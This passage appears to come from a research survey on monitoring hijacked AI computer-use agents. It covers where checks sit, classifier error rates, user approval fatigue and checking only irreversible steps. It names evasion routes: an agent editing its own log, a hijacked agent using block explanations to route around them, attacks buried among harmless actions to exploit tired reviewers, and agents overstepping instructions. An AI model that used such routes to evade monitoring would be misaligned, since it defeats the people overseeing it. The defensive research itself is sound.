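All of these checks depend on an accurate record of what the agent did, and tampered software can falsify that record. The operating system receives the mouse event, and the browser can record which element the click reached and what web request followed. A monitor that takes its record from them doesn't have to rely on the agent's report. The monitor should also run where the agent can't change it, since an agent with terminal access might otherwise edit the log.

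The monitor has to act after the agent proposes an action and before the computer performs it. *Visual Confused Deputy* places its check at this point, outside the agent's own perception of the screen. *Tactile* (2026) describes software that makes such a check easier by having the agent choose, where possible, a named object such as a button instead of coordinates. The software also records what the agent observed, selected and did.

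The screen can change between the check and the click. The defence in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) takes a new screenshot and inspects the open windows just before the agent clicks, which adds less than a tenth of a second. It blocked none of 30 harmless trials, but with so few trials, the true false-positive rate could still be nearly 10%.

A monitor attached to the Send button would miss a script that sends the same email. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore argues for checking the effect, in this case sending the email, so that the same check applies whether the agent clicks, runs a command or calls another program. This matters more as vendors encourage agents to write programs instead of clicking buttons.

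The monitor also needs to know where an action leads. The browser can often supply a link's address before the click, and a mail program can supply the address behind a familiar name. Claude Code similarly checks whether a destination is public, private or trusted before the agent uploads code to it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If the destination is set only after the click, the monitor has to hold the web request instead, as COBRA does.

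### Choosing a response

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Risk if the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | Storage, and someone's time later | The harm goes ahead |
| Recheck | Another model call | The recheck clears a real hijack |
| Ask the agent to revise | A few seconds | The agent finds another route to the attacker's goal |
| Ask the user | An interruption | The user approves |
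| Block the action | The task may fail | The agent remains hijacked |
| End the session | The task is left unfinished | Earlier harm remains |

Rechecking flagged actions can greatly reduce false alarms. In auto mode, a fast classifier gives a yes-or-no answer, and a slower one reasons about the actions it flags. On 10,000 real tool calls, the fast classifier alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for the two together. But adding the slower classifier raised the share of simulated data thefts missed from 1.8% to 5.7%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, misses rose from 6.6% to 17%. The likelihood ratio for data theft still rose from about 12 to 236, because the false alarm rate fell proportionally much more than the detection rate.

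Both classifiers read the same input, so this improvement doesn't come from independent evidence. Anthropic had told the fast one to lean towards blocking, so it made many mistakes that the slower one could easily correct. DeAction's longer analysis improved much less on the results of its fast check.

Asking the agent to revise its action, as DeAction's correction loop does, makes the remaining false alarms less disruptive. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and sends the agent an explanation. The user is interrupted in only about 7% of chats. The explanation could also help a hijacked agent find a way around the block, so its attempts need a limit. Auto mode stops and asks a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

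Sometimes the action is right but a setting on the page is wrong, such as a subscription the shop has already ticked at checkout. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes a defence that corrects the page before the agent continues, which avoids both the unwanted purchase and a failed task.

### How users handle repeated requests

Asking the user to approve a flagged action gives limited protection because people approve nearly everything. Claude Code users accept 97% of permission requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

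Anthropic ran this study on its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, given this result, a user's approval is very weak evidence that a request is safe. If people approve 86.4% of dangerous requests and 97% of requests overall, an approval lowers the chance that a request is dangerous by only about 11%.

People may also not notice when they start checking an agent's work less carefully. The 12 users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) could describe doing this but might not recognise it at the time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, requests didn't explain what the command would do.

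Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for 25 requests and then tires. When the system sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of actions. The simulation assumes fatigue, so it can't show how quickly real people tire. An attacker could exploit fatigue by burying an attack among harmless actions. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the simulated attack a 40% chance of approval. When it sent 26%, the attack kept failing until there were about 100 harmless actions.

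How users respond also seems to depend on what they are asked. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual permission requests. They probably rejected many of those plans because they were unsatisfactory rather than dangerous, but they were at least reading them. "Send 14 messages to an address that isn't in your contacts?" gives a user something to judge, unlike "Allow a click at (1306, 894)?"

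### Checking only consequential steps

A monitor can reserve its stricter checks for steps that are hard to undo, such as sending, paying, deleting, installing software or granting access. These are probably a small share of what agents do. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's research, 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, though the share may differ for clicks.

Suppose an agent runs 1,000 sessions of 30 steps each, and an attacker hijacks one session for four steps, the last of which is a click on Send. The other 999 sessions contain 300 consequential steps between them. At DeAction's benchmark error rates, the two approaches compare as follows.

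| | Check every step | Check consequential steps |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent steps checked | About 30,000 | 300 |
| Hijacked steps checked | 4 | 1 |
| False alarms | About 2,040 | About 20 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.15% | 3.6% |

The share of checked steps that are hijacked rises from about one in 7,500 to one in 300, and the number of false alarms falls by 99%. But the detector now has one chance to catch the hijack instead of four.

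Checking whether the recipient is known can then make it worthwhile to ask a person. Suppose 90% of hijacked consequential steps involve an unknown recipient, compared with 5% of innocent ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 18. If the recipient check's errors are independent of DeAction's, about 40% of the steps that set off both signals will be real hijacks. There would be about one false alarm per 1,000 sessions, few enough for a user to read each request properly.

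It is hard to know in advance which steps are consequential. A click on "Continue" may look harmless but download a program. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) reserves one safeguard for a few known points, such as a final click on "Pay now", but also runs a verifier before every action that changes the computer's state. It checks even reversible actions because there may be no later component that can undo a mistake. A developer could similarly run an automatic check that takes little compute on every such action, and ask the user only about consequential actions that still look suspicious.
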